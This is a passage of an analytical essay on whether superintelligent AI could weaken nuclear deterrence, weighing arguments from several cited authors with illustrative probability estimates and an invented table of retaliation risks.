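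This is a good reason not to base a defense plan on unlimited AI, but it isn't evidence that a new method of disarming a rival is impossible. The forum post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* accepts that undermining mutual assured destruction is "a high bar" but holds that a state with superintelligence might do it in several ways. Goldstein and Salib think the most common mistake is to underrate how much AI could change, and the second most common is to assume that it could do anything.

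Fearon suggests asking what even a superintelligence could not do. It could not travel faster than light, predict a coin toss that a general makes in a private room, or forecast with certainty whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028. It also could not turn a brilliant weapon design into a working force without factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another.

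These limits are real, but most leave a disarming strike possible, and Fearon grants that they are not tight. If a missile crew chooses its hiding place by tossing a coin, AI can't predict where the truck will go, but a satellite might watch it drive there. The limit on organizations is a stronger reason to expect deterrence to survive, because an attacker would need many people to build and operate its sensors and weapons. That limit would weaken if machines did most of the work, as Aschenbrenner expects.

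Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an invention that no one has described, but a state can prepare by protecting its weapons in several unrelated ways. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could station missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships could not hunt them. But lakes are much smaller than oceans, and Lake Qinghai is only about 30 meters deep. The laser satellites that Pimpale describes could detect submarines down to 200 meters in clear weather.

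Suppose a state has three kinds of protection, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing because of an unforeseen invention. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 percent. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that a superintelligence finds ways around all of them, that chance rises to slightly more than 5 percent. Several kinds of protection therefore work well against a single surprising invention, but much less well against an AI that keeps producing new ones.

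### Leaders who want a sure bet

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think states are unlikely to attempt a disarming strike unless they are almost certain it will succeed. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the attacker would need "close to 100% certainty". Their argument combines a technical judgment that such certainty is nearly impossible to reach with a prediction that leaders will be unwilling to strike without it. The prediction assumes that leaders can safely wait.

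Leaders who believe waiting is safe might need a 99 percent chance of success before striking first. If they instead thought waiting had a 20 percent chance of ending in a disaster as bad as a failed strike, they would need only a 79 percent chance of success, by the break-even formula for a first strike.

Winter-Levy suggests that leaders would rather wait because they know what nuclear war looks like, while life after a rival has won the AI race is much harder to picture and might not be so bad. That could restrain a government that has heard little about superintelligence, but one whose advisers insist that the winner will rule the world may imagine something terrible. Winter-Levy and Lalwani advise American officials to be careful with claims about racing to build a decisive weapon first. If officials took this advice, rivals would have less reason to fear waiting, and the prediction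 that leaders will demand near-certainty would be more likely to be right.

The prediction fits a state with a secure and growing lead better than a state in a crisis. In the interview, Luisa Rodriguez pointed out that an attack by 300 nuclear weapons is extremely different from an attack by five. If leaders believed that a rival was about to launch 300, a strike that destroyed 295 of them could look like the best protection available, even though it would not be a splendid first strike. Kaysen reasoned similarly when he planned a raid in 1961, and he gave it only a fair chance of success.

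Uncertainty about whether a strike would work therefore does not guarantee that nobody will try it. Fearon allows for this by treating a crisis as more dangerous than peacetime. The uncertainty makes a planned peacetime strike less tempting, but it is much less reassuring when each side fears that the other will strike first.

### Countermeasures and a fast takeoff

Much of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's confidence comes from countermeasures such as decoys and road netting, but even the simplest of these take some time to put in place. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened state adapts. If the state adapts too slowly, a dangerous "window" opens in which its weapons are vulnerable.

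Suppose an attacker needs four years to deploy a new system, while its rival needs one year to notice and two more to respond. The rival is ready a year before the attacker deploys, so no window opens. If AI cuts the attacker's time to one year and the rival's times stay the same, the window lasts two years. If the rival notices immediately and can respond within a year, there is no window.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that their case would be weaker in a fast takeoff, in which an AI system goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Lalwani said that this "could really change the calculus on the nuclear deterrence question". In their article, they also warn security experts not to dismiss the possibility that fully automated AI research could produce a sudden jump in abilities. They want governments to watch for signs of such a jump and to bring AI and nuclear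 experts together before it happens.

They still expect some obstacles. An armed force would have to test new systems, rewrite its plans and persuade its leaders to trust them, even if the technical breakthrough came overnight. But the rival's bureaucracy would cause delays too, because its intelligence service has to notice the breakthrough, its leaders have to believe the report, and its missile crews have to change their habits. These delays favor the side that has less to change, which puts a country that depends on submarines at a disadvantage. Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that a breakthrough in tracking submarines would be especially worrying for the United States, which keeps a larger share of its warheads at sea than Russia or China does.

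Some protections would remain effective even after a sudden leap in AI. China, Russia and the United States have command bunkers at least 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Better sensors would not help an attacker, because even a bunker whose location is known would be hard to destroy. But the bunkers protect only the people who would order retaliation, not the missiles or radio links they would need.

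Winter-Levy also points out that states have responded to one another's new weapons for 80 years without nuclear deterrence collapsing. That record suggests deterrence would survive a gradual change or a modest lead. It can't show that deterrence would survive a lead of any size, because no nuclear power has ever faced a rival that made decades of technological progress within a year or two. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recommends Cold War thinking to strategists who study AI, provided they use it with discernment. They could check how long states had to respond in each Cold War example.

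### Between intact and disrupted deterrence

Goldstein and Salib argue that if AI does not disrupt nuclear deterrence, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world. If AI does disrupt it, they argue, the world is in grave danger whoever wins, because threatened states will take great risks to save their deterrents, and nothing will restrain the winner if those states fail.

They are unsure which is more likely. One reason they think arsenals may be resilient is that nuclear weapons are simple, old technology. The first bombs contained no computing equipment, and missiles can work with 1950s technology. This suggests that AI would struggle to hack the weapons themselves, but old technology doesn't make a missile any harder to find or destroy.

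The two-way division also leaves out a deterrent that AI weakens without destroying. The table gives an invented example in which a stronger state is considering three actions against a nuclear rival, each with a different chance of provoking a nuclear reply. The last three columns show the average number of warheads that would hit the stronger state, depending on how many the rival could deliver.

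| Action | Chance of a nuclear reply | If 300 would arrive | If 10 would arrive | If 1 would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invade the rival | 90% | 270 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Seize an island the rival claims | 5% | 15 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Defeat the rival's partner in a proxy war | 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Suppose the stronger state will take any action that would bring fewer than one retaliatory warhead on average. If 300 warheads would arrive if the rival retaliated, the rival's arsenal protects both its territory and the island. If 10 would arrive, it protects only the territory, and if one would arrive, it protects neither. Goldstein and Salib's description of intact deterrence fits the 300-warhead case, and their description of disrupted deterrence fits the one-warhead case. The 10-warhead case falls between the two, because the rival is safe from conquest but can no longer protect the island.

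Real leaders would not calculate so precisely. A leader who thought like McGeorge Bundy might refuse even a 5 percent risk of losing a city over an island. The rival might also become quicker to use its weapons as it lost confidence in them. But the example shows that a lead in AI could bring a state gains long before it could safely disarm a rival.

The dangers would also begin early. A government could adopt the automatic launch systems that Goldstein and Salib describe while most of its weapons were still safe, just because it was less sure than before that they would survive an attack. Slightly weaker deterrence could therefore raise the risk of accidental war without giving the leading state much power.

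### Deterrents that buy time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between the two sides. Nuclear weapons would at first deter the leading state from attacking, because it could not be certain enough of success. The threatened state could use that time to build better protection, which would delay an attack further. But a state without comparable AI could not improve its forces fast enough, and the paper predicts that even nuclear powers in that position would eventually lose their independence.

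The argument depends on how long each round of improvements lasts. Suppose the first round protects the weaker state for six years, and each later round lasts half as long as the one before because the leading state's research keeps accelerating. The weaker state would then gain no more than 12 years, however many rounds it completed. If its own AI kept every round effective for six years, the protection would never run out. Pimpale also thinks that building more weapons would help only in the short term, and that sabotaging the leader's AI program would work only if the weaker state acted early. A treaty could limit missile defenses or satellites, but Pimpale sees no incentive for the leader to sign one that benefits only its rival.

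China can probably use the time well. According to the essay, it is likely to use its own AI to automate its factories, protect its leaders from AI persuasion and develop new weapons. Until the flood of new technology slows down, China would only have to keep the United States unsure of the result of a strike, not make a strike impossible. This prediction is weaker if the American lead grows very quickly, or if American leaders are so afraid of waiting that they would strike without being nearly certain of success.

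The prediction about Russia doesn't require a disarming strike. If the American and Chinese economies grew explosively and Russia's did not, Russia would lose its influence in trade and energy and have little left but nuclear threats. The author compares this to the Soviet Union, which collapsed without a military defeat, partly because of the cost of an arms race. The comparison supports the claim that a nuclear state can decline and break up, but it doesn't show that the state would lose its deterrent, because Russia inherited the Soviet arsenal and could still retaliate. The author also allows that China might supply Russia with computing power and advanced AI models.

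The leading state might speed up a rival's decline through salami-slicing, which means taking many small gains, none large enough to provoke a war. In the essay's example, the United States wants Taiwan to be independent. It slowly builds overwhelming conventional forces and uses propaganda to convince China's elite that a war over the island would be unwinnable. It could also damage Chinese industry with deniable automated attacks. The author warns that nobody can reliably predict which step will provoke a nuclear response. If each of 20 steps had an independent 3 percent chance of provoking one, the chance that at least one step did would be about 46 percent.

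Small nuclear powers have fewer warheads and less varied forces, and most of them depend more on other countries. China, for example, has influence over North Korea through its coal and food imports. The essay's author therefore thinks these states are much easier to disarm and to pressure. Even so, defending against them may be expensive. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was discussing a missile defense that could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles. Economic weakness also may not be enough to bring down such a government. North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, years before it tested a nuclear weapon.
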